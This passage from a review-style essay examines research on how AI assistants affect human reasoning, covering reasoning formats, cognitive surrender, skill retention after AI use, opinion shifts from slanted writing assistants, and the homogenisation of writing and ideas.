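These comparisons rest on at most 50 judgments per format, divided between correct and flawed traces, because each person searched for mistakes in only one problem. If the division was roughly equal, the false-alarm rates represent about two false alarms for plain chains and five for subproblems. People also saw the same problem six times and could have spotted a flaw by comparing versions, which an ordinary user can't do. Each format came from its own prompt, so the traces differed in wording and detail as well as layout. The high score for plain chains is promising,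 but a larger experiment could easily change the ranking.

### Steps and questions in fact-checking

An assistant can also lead a user through an argument without presenting it as the model's own thinking. *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi et al., July 2026) compared eight ways of advising people on whether a claim was true. Ninety-eight people judged 40 claims. After giving a first answer, they could ask for advice, which they did 77% of the time, and then change their answers.

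One kind of advice stated the key evidence, and another turned that evidence into a chain of deductions. For the claim that the Great Wall of China is made of reinforced concrete, the first deduction was that the wall didn't need concrete's strength because it only had to withstand weapons such as swords and spears. The second was that such weapons point to a time before modern machines, when builders used stone or packed earth. Other kinds of advice asked a question, added loosely related facts, left out something important or included obvious nonsense.

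Across all the claims, accuracy rose from 56% before advice to 72% after it. Step-by-step advice raised it by about 22 points. The paper describes this as the largest gain in one place but describes the gain from the plain statement of evidence as the largest in another, so it doesn't establish that steps were better than a direct answer. People took nearly 12 seconds longer per claim with steps than with a direct answer.

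Questions produced no improvement and took 18 seconds longer than the direct answer. People still became more confident after every kind of advice, including the questions. They liked the advice with loosely related facts best, but it did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

Sabouri and colleagues call the study exploratory, and its design makes the rankings unreliable. Each kind of advice always accompanied the same five claims, so one kind may have done better because its claims were easier to correct. Nonsense advice raised accuracy by about 18 points, perhaps because it made people suspicious. Since 26 of the 40 claims were false, people who answered "false" when advice seemed strange would often have been right without thinking harder.

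The poor result for questions seems to conflict with an earlier experiment. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid. Some received explanations from an AI system that was always correct, and others received the same kind of information phrased as questions. The questions made people better at recognising flawed logic than the explanations or no feedback did.

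The two tasks probably required different things. Someone looking for a gap in an argument already has the argument, and a question can direct their attention to the gap. Sabouri and colleagues' participants often lacked a fact they needed. For the claim that Phil Knight founded the sportswear company ASICS, the advice was a question about how Nike and ASICS were connected, which is little help to someone who doesn't know that Knight co-founded Nike. An assistant could usefully ask the nurse whether she would still be better off if her partner spent six months out of work, because she can work that out. If it asked how many hospitals in the new city are hiring, she would have to look it up.

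Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a guidance page for designers, cites the experiment by Danry and colleagues and suggests putting questions beside an AI's output to encourage critical thinking. It also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire, and tells designers to test them with real users.

### Making users examine a plan

Assistants often show users a plan for longer tasks. Reading the plan could help a user catch a misunderstanding early, but the user could also approve it because it looks orderly. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompts could make people examine such plans properly.

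In the experiment, 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a deliberate fault, such as a missing or irrelevant step, which carried over into the draft. Before giving their final feedback, some participants had to pick a step and say what the AI had assumed in choosing it. Others had to identify the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

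People who examined assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered the what-if questions accepted it most often. These two groups differed from each other by a statistically significant amount, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The experiment therefore gives better evidence for choosing the assumptions prompt over the what-if prompt than for using a prompt at all.

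A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the comparison with the control group harder to interpret. According to the paper, people who examined assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback, even though their simple average was higher. The adjusted analysis also reverses the order of all four groups and makes faulty plans seem easier to judge than sound ones, again contradicting the averages. One possible explanation is that the analysis counted inaccurate answers as successes. If so, the assumptions prompt did beat the control, but the paper doesn't give enough information to confirm this.

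The better prompt, which asked about assumptions, may also have given participants more help. A language model had written possible assumptions for each step, and participants could choose from these or write their own, whereas the what-if questions came from a general template. A list of specific assumptions can point users towards a fault even if they do little thinking of their own. A fair comparison of the two kinds of reasoning would need equally specific prompts.

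As in the other experiments, people's opinions were a poor guide to what worked. They rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either one alone, but doing both did not significantly reduce their acceptance of faulty work. In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant described examining a step and noticing that the AI had assumed it had information that wasn't in the source document, which is the kind of error the exercise is meant to reveal. Users can take a more active role by editing the reasoning themselves. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented it as an editable tree, which 16 users said gave them more control.

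### Reading steps and thinking in steps

These experiments give good evidence that showing reasoning can change how much people trust an AI while they use it, and weaker evidence that some formats make its mistakes easier to find. They don't test whether users internalise the steps. None of the researchers then gave people a new problem to solve on their own to see whether they would set out their reasoning in steps.

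*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) comes closer, because it concerns what people learn from an AI's explanations. People's own decision-making skills improved more when the explanations contrasted the AI's reasoning with what a person was likely to think than when they were one-sided. But people could have gained skill without adopting the form of the explanations.

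The hiring experiment could be adapted to test whether reading the AI's reasoning changes the form of people's own reasoning. Its participants already made a first decision on every candidate before seeing the AI's recommendation. If they also wrote down their reasons, researchers could see whether people who had read the AI's comparisons with past candidates began to make such comparisons themselves, and whether they did so more often than people who had seen only the spinner.

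## What remains when the assistant is taken away

Suppose the nurse has asked an assistant about every big decision for a year, and now has to choose a care home for her father without it. She might choose badly because she is out of practice. She might hold an opinion she picked up from the assistant, such as that small homes are kinder than large ones. Or she might draw two columns on a sheet of paper, because that is how the assistant laid out her earlier choices. A researcher could detect any of these changes with an unaided test, meaning a later task done without the assistant, but only by looking for that particular change.

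If an assistant sets out its reasoning in columns, the only evidence that the format had lasted would be users still reasoning in columns after the assistant was taken away. Most researchers who have taken an assistant away have measured performance. Some have asked about opinions, and very few have looked at how people reason.

### Weaker performance

Some of the most striking results about reliance on AI come from experiments where people could use the assistant throughout. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They contrast it with offloading part of a task, such as a sum, while still thinking about the rest.

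Their three experiments involved 1,372 people and 9,593 attempts at puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven such puzzles. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People with access consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71.0% right when ChatGPT's answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, including puzzles on which they didn't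 consult it. They were also 11.7 percentage points more confident overall than people working alone, although about half of ChatGPT's answers were wrong.

The 79.8% figure probably overstates how often people surrendered. The wrong answers were the ones intuition suggests, and people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, so some of those who followed the AI would have made the same mistake without it. Others may have checked the answer and missed the error. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm. When people received payment and feedback for each puzzle, they rejected wrong advice 42% of the time instead of 20%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. This suggests that at least some could catch the errors when they had a reason to try.

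In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, Nave compared critical thinking to a muscle that people might lose. His experiments with Shaw can't show whether this happens, because they measured behaviour while people were using the AI. The second and third experiments did include one puzzle without the AI, at a random point, but as a baseline. Comparing people who reached that puzzle early with people who reached it late might reveal an aftereffect, though only one lasting a few minutes.

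Other research suggests that relying on AI may leave people less capable without it. Shaw and Nave cite endoscopy research in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to an AI became worse at unaided diagnosis. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and how much they retained, and argues that calculators had no such effect because they left the reasoning to the student. Surrender is one possible explanation. Another is that the students learned less mathematics because they spent less time on it.

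In *Borrowed or kept?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) directly tested what people could do after the AI was gone. They had 900 Chinese-speaking students and early-career workers write an essay on either banning private cars from city centres or moving to a four-day working week, and randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first group had to let a language model produce the argument and use its text with as few changes as possible. Participants in the second group had to submit their own position and an outline before the AI panel opened. They then compared their points with the model's, recorded at least one disagreement, and wrote the final version in their own words. The third group had no AI.

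Fifteen to twenty minutes later, everyone wrote about the other topic without AI. Two raters, who didn't know which group anyone had been in, scored the reasoning from 1 to 7. Among the 659 people in the main analysis, those who had adopted the AI's text scored 0.38 points lower than the group that had not used AI (d = −0.28, a small effect). Those who had written their own position first scored 0.21 points higher than the group that had not used AI, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes.

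The researchers did not formally preregister the study, although they had a dated internal plan. They excluded 20% of the own-position group, 24% of the adoption group and 35% of the group without AI. The share was highest in the group without AI because they removed 69 people whose supposedly unaided essays looked AI-written, a judgment that is hard to verify. The result barely changed when they put those people back or estimated the missing scores of all 900, so the exclusions probably don't explain it.

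The group sizes are harder to explain. Liu and colleagues assigned people in balanced blocks of six within six categories of participant, which should have kept any two groups within 12 people of each other. Yet the groups began with 278, 294 and 328 people. A gap of 50 couldn't come from incomplete final blocks, which is the paper's explanation.

A larger difficulty is that the groups differed in much more than their use of AI. People who wrote their own position first also compared arguments, revised more, spent about a minute longer and reported more effort. The group without AI had just written a whole essay, which may have warmed them up for the next one. But this doesn't seem to be the full explanation, because they scored almost the same as on an essay at the start of the session, while the adoption group's scores fell by 0.49 points. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a group that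 spends the first stage on an unrelated task. They also decline to call the result a loss of skill, since people may just have kept working in a shallow way for the next 15 minutes.

The researchers also mention the possibility that people reused a template they had just adopted from the AI. The scores are weak evidence against this, because raters judged originality by comparison with templated answers, and the adoption group did about as well as people who hadn't used AI. But the raters weren't looking at layout. The researchers logged every AI response, so someone could compare the structure of each AI draft with that of the essay its reader wrote afterwards.

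### Weeks of practice

A single session can't show what happens to people who use an assistant regularly. *Layer-sensitive cognitive offloading in generative AI-assisted writing* (Chen, 2026) followed six English-writing classes at a Chinese university for eight weeks. Two classes wrote without AI. Two could ask AI for questions, feedback and alternative outlines, but not for finished paragraphs or complete arguments, and had to explain what they did with its suggestions. The other two could use it for anything. Of 180 students, 168 completed the study. The table gives their average marks for writing quality on a scale of 1 to 5.

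| Classes | Unaided essay at the start | Three assignments | Unaided essay in week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.22 | 3.57 | 3.66 |
| Limited AI, with explanations | 3.25 | 3.83 | 3.88 |
| Open use of AI | 3.20 | 4.02 | 3.59 |

Students with open use wrote the best essays while they had the AI and the weakest after it was taken away. The pattern was similar for "higher-order thinking", a mark covering depth of argument, use of evidence, judgment and revision. The final averages for that mark were 3.60 for the group without AI, 3.83 for the group with limited AI and 3.43 for the group with open use.

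Students with open use still improved at writing without AI, from 3.20 to 3.59, only slightly less than the students who had no AI. The clearest difference is between limited and open use. Even that is uncertain, because Chen assigned whole classes, with only two in each condition, so one unusually good class could have changed the result. Tests that took this into account gave p-values from 0.050 to 0.063 for the four main outcomes, at or just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The limited-use students also had to justify their decisions, which may have helped more than the limits themselves.

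The final essay came soon after the last AI-assisted assignment. *Personalized GenAI coaching and self-regulation in L2 writing* (Yuan, 2026) added a longer delay in a nine-week study, with unaided essays in weeks 1, 6 and 9. In between, 92 students completed four assignments with the same AI. One group received prompts that explained why a strategy would help with their current draft and ended with an open question. The other received prewritten prompts, such as a reminder to review the thesis statement.

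Students with the personalised prompts reported depending less on AI, straight after the training and three weeks later. There was no clear difference between the groups in how their writing developed (p = 0.101). Because everyone used AI, the study can't show how using it affected either group. It does show that researchers can vary the form of an assistant's guidance, take the assistant away and test people weeks later. But Yuan's essay scores measured qualities such as content and vocabulary, and a student could improve on all of them without retaining the strategy behind a prompt.

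### What people ask for

The way people talk to an assistant may predict how well they manage without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had people solve a board-game position with an assistant and then related positions alone. The assistant could always give the best next move on request. An exploratory study used Connect Four with 139 people, and a second used Othello with 111 people who had the assistant and 100 who didn't.

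In Othello, people who more often explained their own thinking to the assistant did better later without it (a correlation of 0.36, on a scale from −1 to 1). People who more often asked for the move did worse later (−0.22), although they had done better while the assistant was available (0.375). People also tended to play better unaided if the assistant had more often described the current board (0.227), and worse if it had more often given them the next move (−0.243).

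A format could plausibly make such a difference, because a player who is told which squares are open still has to choose a move, unlike one who is told "play a7". The paper calls the board descriptions explanations, but its coding rules define them as statements of the position without evaluation. Human and AI coders also agreed only moderately on which replies contained them, so the correlation for board descriptions is less trustworthy than the one for next-move answers.

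None of these correlations shows what caused the later performance. Some players may have both talked more about their reasoning and played better because they like to think things through. The researchers controlled for self-rated skill and for the quality of a first move made before the assistant appeared, but those are crude measures. They did show that rewording a user's message as a direct request makes the assistant more likely to supply the move. The researchers did not randomly assign players to receive descriptions or moves, and doing so would be the obvious next step.

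On average, using the assistant made little difference to later unaided play. People who had used it finished those games with 0.25 more discs out of 64 than people who had never had it, and the true difference could easily be zero. They still rated their unaided performance higher. Only those who explained their thinking in at least 40% of their messages did clearly better than the group without AI, by 1.78 discs.

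### The essay and brain-activity study

The 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attracted wide attention because it recorded brain activity. The researchers used EEG, which measures electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp, while 54 people wrote essays with a language model, a search engine or neither. After three sessions, 18 people returned for a fourth, in which those who had used the language model wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it.

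The researchers reported that language-model users had the weakest connections between brain areas and were the worst at quoting their own essays. These differences did not fully disappear when people in that group wrote without the model. Only the fourth session tested this, so the evidence for a lasting effect comes from a fraction of an already small sample.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in a comment on the study, estimate that it needed about 159 participants. The fourth session repeated earlier essay topics but had no group that repeated a topic with the same tool, so familiarity with the topics could have affected the results. The study's researchers also ran up to 1,000 analyses of the brain data without saying how they chose them, and they contradict themselves about which group quoted its essays more accurately in the last session. Stanković and colleagues add that people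 who used a search engine could quote their essays about as well as people who used no tool, which counts against the idea that any outside help builds up a mental debt.

Even a perfect version of this study would reveal little about reasoning formats. Weaker connections might reflect a change of strategy, lower motivation or a shift in attention, and people naturally find it harder to quote sentences they didn't write. The *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* asks journalists not to say that AI makes people "dumb".

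### Retained opinions

An assistant can change people's opinions even when they write most of the words themselves. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others used an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and had been secretly instructed to favour one side.

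Afterwards, 45% of the people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The shifts were small in both directions (d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one). Most people didn't notice the slant. Only 10% of those whose views matched the assistant's said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose views differed.

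People who wrote their posts alone tended to begin with good points about social media, move on to bad ones and finish critically. People with a slanted assistant wrote more favourably or more critically from the first sentence, but they still became more critical towards the end. The assistant changed what they argued but not the general course of the argument. However, it was completing single sentences, so it had no layout that users could adopt.

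Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues tested more topics and more people in two newer experiments, described in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. They report that 2,582 people wrote about important social issues with slanted AI suggestions, and that their attitudes in a survey after the task moved towards the AI's position. The researchers had preregistered both experiments, which makes it less likely that they picked out a favourable result afterwards.

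One reason may be that suggestions change where a writer's ideas come from. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people with an opinionated assistant stop searching their memories for ideas and start judging and extending the ones on the screen. This change in thinking occurs while the suggestions are appearing. Without them, a writer has nothing to react to and may go back to searching her memory.

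In the 2023 experiment, the task took about six minutes on average, so the opinions had outlasted the suggestions by only a few minutes. That is a little like the income experiment, in which people's confidence stayed closer to the AI's for a short time after they stopped using it. Attitudes can last longer when people discuss them at length. Brinkmann and colleagues cite research in which conversations with language models persistently weakened belief in conspiracy theories.

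A person's opinion can change, even permanently, without any change in how she reasons. Someone who has come to think that social media is good for society may have weighed the new points exactly as she weighed the old ones. To find a change in her reasoning, a researcher would have to look at how she decides about something the assistant never discussed.

### A strategy learned from a machine

The best evidence that people can learn a way of reasoning from a machine comes from a game about accepting losses. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) had 1,155 people move through networks of linked positions. Each link changed the player's score, from a loss of 50 points to a gain of 400. Players made ten moves and could see only the links from their current position.

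A player who avoids losses can earn up to 2,000 points by taking ten links worth 200 each. But a player who accepts three early losses reaches links worth 400 and can take seven of those:

7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650

People dislike losing points and hardly ever discover this for themselves. A learning program found it after about five minutes of training.

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three players in the first generation were machines. All other players were people. From the second generation on, players looked at the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player's moves on four networks, copied them, and tried each network themselves. Then they played four new networks alone, and the next generation could learn from those games.

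The machines played only in the first generation, so people in the third and later generations could learn the strategy only from other people. The strategy survived to the last generation in 9 of the 15 mixed populations and died out in the other six. The researchers classified populations by their best players, so a strategy could count as surviving even if not everyone used it. Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person.

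Players also wrote down how they approached the game. Three coders, who didn't know which kind of population a player came from, checked whether these notes mentioned deliberately accepting losses. In each later generation of the mixed populations, about 30% to 50% of players mentioned this, while almost nobody in the all-human populations did. Only the researchers saw the notes, so players couldn't have copied the wording from one another. Memorising a route would not have helped because every network was new to the player.

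This is good evidence of internalisation. People used a strategy that a machine had used first, applied it to new cases, and many could explain it. It is also one of the few experiments in which researchers examined the reasoning as well as the result. But the players had learned the strategy only minutes earlier and were still playing the same game. A person who gives up 50 points in a network game might still refuse to pay for a training course that would raise her wages in two years.

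Experts have learned from machines in a similar way. Brinkmann and colleagues cite a study in which chess grandmasters applied strategic concepts extracted from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, after seeing only a few examples. They also cite evidence that people have become better at the board game Go since a related program, AlphaGo, beat a world champion. The grandmasters knew chess well enough to see what was unusual about the examples, which a beginner might have missed.

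### Why a format is harder to pass on

Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery can change how people solve problems only if it is hard for people to find themselves, possible for them to learn, and visibly better than what they already do. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, meets only some of these conditions. Its predictions are extremely good, but biologists haven't learned to make them in their heads.

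An assistant's formats are easy to learn, since anyone can see how a two-column list works and copy it. But people wrote lists and numbered steps long before they had assistants, so these formats are rarely new. The greater problem is that users can't see whether a format is better. In the network game, by contrast, players could compare the scores of five earlier players before choosing whom to learn from, and 90% of the first learners chose a machine. In a computer simulation of the game, machines gave the population no lasting advantage if learners chose whom to learn from at random.

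The nurse has no such scores. If she uses a pro-con list and likes her new job, she can't know whether she would have liked the old one more, or whether she would have made the same choice without the list. If the move goes badly, she may blame the rent or the ward manager rather than the list. Her results therefore give her little reason to either keep using the list or give it up.

Formats could still spread for other reasons. People keep habits that feel tidy or save effort, and they copy what their employers and colleagues seem to expect. A person might see the same layout thousands of times, whereas players in the network game saw four demonstrations. Brinkmann and colleagues also point out that when a machine has many users, someone is more likely to learn its strategy and pass it on. The network experiment doesn't rule out the spread of formats, but it gives little support for it because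 it tested a strategy that won.

### The missing experiment

To find out whether people keep using a format after the assistant is taken away, researchers would need to combine methods they have so far used separately. They could first ask people to think through a difficult choice in any way they liked, which would show who already wrote lists or numbered steps. Then they could randomly assign people either to use an assistant that always answered in one format (a pro-con list, an argument map, numbered steps or ordinary paragraphs) or to work on the same decisions without an assistant.

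The four assistants would have to give the same claims, evidence and advice, with the same degree of confidence. Wang and colleagues came close to this when they compared argument maps with text. A percentage alone wouldn't fit this design, because it leaves out the reasons. To study percentages, researchers could give everyone the same reasons and state the assistant's confidence as "70%" to some people and in words to others, after checking that readers took the words to mean about 70%.

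People would use their assistant for several weeks on realistic choices, such as jobs, flats and holidays. Half of each group might only read its answers, while the other half might have to fill in part of the layout, such as the weights in a list. The Princeton students who learned argument mapping spent months building maps, so testing only readers could miss an effect that depends on practice.

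The researchers would then remove the assistant and ask people to make a decision on a subject it had never covered. If people had used it to choose jobs and flats, they might be asked how to settle a family quarrel over an inheritance. The instructions would have to avoid words like "pros", "cons" and "steps", and even "list your reasons" would push people towards a list. Some people could write to a friend about the problem and others could talk it through aloud. Someone who has only become used to bullet points might drop them when speaking, but someone who has learned to weigh reasons against each other would probably still weigh them.

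Coders who didn't know which group each participant was in would record whether the participant sorted reasons into two sides, weighted them, linked claims to objections, put numbers on probabilities or worked in a fixed order. They would score the quality of the decision separately, so that nobody mistook a loss of skill for a change of format. The participants would face another new choice a month or more later, ideally in what looked like an unrelated study, so that they wouldn't guess what the researchers hoped to see.

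If the assistant's format changed how people think, those who had read lists would give more two-sided answers than those who had read steps, who would in turn give more step-by-step answers. A rise in lists after using the list assistant wouldn't be enough by itself to show this, because weeks of thinking about decisions might make anyone more organised.

The experiment would need to be fairly large. Suppose 20% of people would sort their reasons into two sides anyway, and a month with the list assistant raised this to 30%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each group would have to be about

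(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are standard for that significance level and chance of detection. Five groups would need about 1,450 people to finish the study, and dividing each group into readers and builders would require more people. That is larger than Liu and colleagues' experiment but similar to the writing-assistant studies. The largest expense would be keeping that many people in the study for two months.

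## Whether users come to think alike

People who share an assistant could become more alike in five ways. Suppose a thousand nurses ask it about a job offer. They might all use the same wording, such as "an exciting next chapter", when they write to their managers. They might settle on the same idea, such as asking for a trial month, or come to share an opinion, such as that careers should come before living near one's parents. They might also reason in the same format, all sorting their considerations into two columns. Finally, they might still think alike when they aren't using the assistant.

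### How researchers measure likeness

To compare what texts mean, researchers usually turn each one into an embedding. This is a long list of numbers, calculated by a language model so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of likeness between two embeddings, A and B, is their cosine similarity:

similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

Here A · B means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results, and |A| and |B| are the lengths of A and B when drawn as arrows. For the tiny embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common. The average score across all pairs measures how alike the whole group is.

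To compare writers' styles, researchers measure a feature of each text, such as average sentence length, and calculate the variance, the average squared distance from the group's mean. A lower variance means the writers are more alike in that feature.

An AI assistant can improve every text in a group while making the texts more alike. Suppose three nurses each suggest a way to shorten waiting times at a clinic. Working alone, they propose text-message reminders, earlier blood tests and an evening session. If they use the same assistant, all three propose reminders, and they explain them better than they would have explained their own ideas. The figures below are invented.

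| | Working alone | With the same assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' ratings out of 10 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 7, 8 |
| Similarity of the three pairs | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 | 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 |
| Mean similarity | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Average words per sentence | 10, 16, 22 | 15, 17, 19 |
| Variance of sentence length | 24 | 2.7 |

Each nurse has a better proposal, but the clinic has one idea to consider instead of three.

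A similarity score is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs of AI answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, compared with about 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts. Much of the similarity comes from answering the same question, so the useful comparison is between people who answered it with an assistant and people who answered it without one.

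Embeddings are also bad at detecting a shared reasoning format. A pro-con list about a job and one about a mortgage would probably get a low similarity score because their subjects differ, even though the reasoning has the same format.

### Wording

The evidence for convergence is clearest for wording. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, analysed more than 880,000 texts. Part of the study observes how writing changed over time, and other parts test what happens when a language model rewrites people's texts.

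The observational part uses stories posted on Reddit, local news articles from Patch, and abstracts of computer science papers, starting in January 2018. For each month, the researchers calculated the variance of a writing-complexity score and used a detection program to estimate how many texts AI had written. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, the variance declined in all three collections, although the abstracts had already been growing more alike. Earlier levels of AI use helped predict later variance for the stories and the abstracts, but the result for the news articles was not statistically significant.

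This kind of prediction doesn't establish a cause, because other things changed in the same years, including who was posting. The Reddit test also allowed for delays of up to 20 months in a series of only 83 months, which is not much data for such a flexible model. And if language models wrote a growing share of the texts outright, the variance could have fallen even if people's own writing stayed as varied as before.

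The rewriting experiment gives better evidence of cause. The researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, and report that this reduced the variance in complexity by 21% to 50%. The reduction was statistically significant in ten of the twelve main combinations of model, instruction and type of text. In one of the other two, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts, the variance rose, though not significantly.

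The rewrites kept most of the original content, with 87% of the similarity scores between originals and rewrites above 0.95. Someone who asks an assistant to tidy up a letter can therefore expect to keep her points but lose some of her style. But these models are now several generations old, and the experiment gave authors no chance to reject changes they disliked.

Rewriting also made it harder for a computer program to guess an author's age, politics or personality, though it still did better than chance. Researchers use such clues to study people's identity and mental health, according to Nature Asia's *Writing tools make language more similar* (2026). Rewriting skewed the program's errors, so it more often overestimated authors' ages and mistook Republicans for Democrats.

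Some of the wording may spread to speech. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) reports that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", are turning up more in everyday conversation. People speak without an assistant completing their sentences, so this would be a lasting effect, but they can pick up new words without changing how they make decisions.

People may also resist becoming more alike. According to a summary of Nature's *AI can 'same-ify' human expression*, some researchers have identified writers who keep a distinctive style, perhaps because they value authenticity over efficiency. A writer can easily drop "delve" once she knows it sounds machine-made, but she would find it much harder to notice that an assistant had given her the same idea as everyone else.

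### Ideas

In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose that language models make the wording of people's writing more varied but the ideas more alike. They tested this with personal statements by 372,793 college applicants. If they are right, a teacher reading differently worded essays could fail to notice how similar their ideas are.

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on ideas, in which 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. A randomly chosen third worked alone, another third could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI ideas.

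Stories by writers with access to five AI ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, meaning how suitable and publishable they seemed. The writers who had done worst on an earlier creativity test gained the most. But the stories in both AI groups were more like the others in their group. On a scale from 0 to 100, their similarity to the average of the other stories rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with five.

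The scores of stories written without AI covered a range of only 8.1 points, so those increases amount to about a tenth of that range. Stories written with AI were also about 5% closer to the AI's ideas than unaided stories were. Doshi and Hauser think that writers anchored on the opening they received. They compare this to a social dilemma, since each writer gains by using the AI but readers as a whole get less variety.

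Anderson and colleagues' brainstorming experiment from the same year had a similar result. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant loss of diversity. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the effect as d = 0.334, about a third of a standard deviation. Publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, did not explain the effect.

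This estimate is much smaller than the loss of about 0.86 standard deviations that *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) reported earlier. Only four of that paper's 28 studies contributed to its figure. The newer estimate is more trustworthy because it draws on many more studies.

The size of the effect depends on the task. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, explains that de Rooij and Biskjaer compared four kinds of task: open-ended divergent thinking (such as listing uses for a paperclip), generating ideas for a defined problem (such as improving public transport), writing, and visual art. Convergence was strongest for the defined problems. Dolan suggests that people rely more on an assistant's suggestions when they need a specific solution. Another reason may be that a defined problem has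 only a few obviously good answers, and an assistant offers the same ones to everybody. Most questions people ask an assistant when making a decision, including the nurse's, are more like improving public transport than finding uses for a paperclip.

The loss of variety also depends on who has the first idea. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, passed stories along a chain of contributors who planned, wrote, reviewed and revised them. All-AI chains produced more creative but less diverse stories than all-human chains. When a person did only the planning and AI did everything else, the stories were as creative as those from all-AI chains and more diverse, and the extra diversity lasted through the later AI stages. When a person did only the revising, diversity rose but creativity fell.

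The comparison needs repeating because it had about 24 chains in each condition. But it fits what Doshi and Hauser found about anchoring. It also suggests that the nurse would keep more of her individuality if she listed her own considerations before asking the assistant than if she edited the assistant's list.

### Writers from two cultures

People from different places who use the same assistant may converge on the habits of one of those places. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had lived in their own country all their lives. Everyone wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen group in each country saw suggestions from GPT-4o for finishing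 their sentences.

AI suggestions raised the average similarity between an Indian essay and an American essay on the same topic from 0.48 to 0.54 (d = 0.44). Essays also became more alike within each country, but by less. To see which country's essays were moving towards the other's, the researchers compared essays by people who had used the AI with essays by people from the other country who hadn't. Using the AI moved Indians' essays towards those of unaided Americans (d = 0.22) more than it moved Americans' essays towards those of unaided Indians (d = 0.12).

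The AI's suggestions had a Western slant. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. No Indian who wrote without the AI chose sushi, but it appeared in three essays by Indians who had the AI. Indians chose Christmas at similar rates without the AI (3 of 24) and with it (5 of 36).

The changes in how people described their own traditions are more telling. One Indian participant without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who used the AI, wrote about sweets, gifts and family gatherings in phrases that would suit almost any holiday. A third, without AI, described making Malabar-style biryani with nutmeg and serving it with lemon pickle and date chutney, while an AI-assisted essay praised biryani's "rich flavors and spices".

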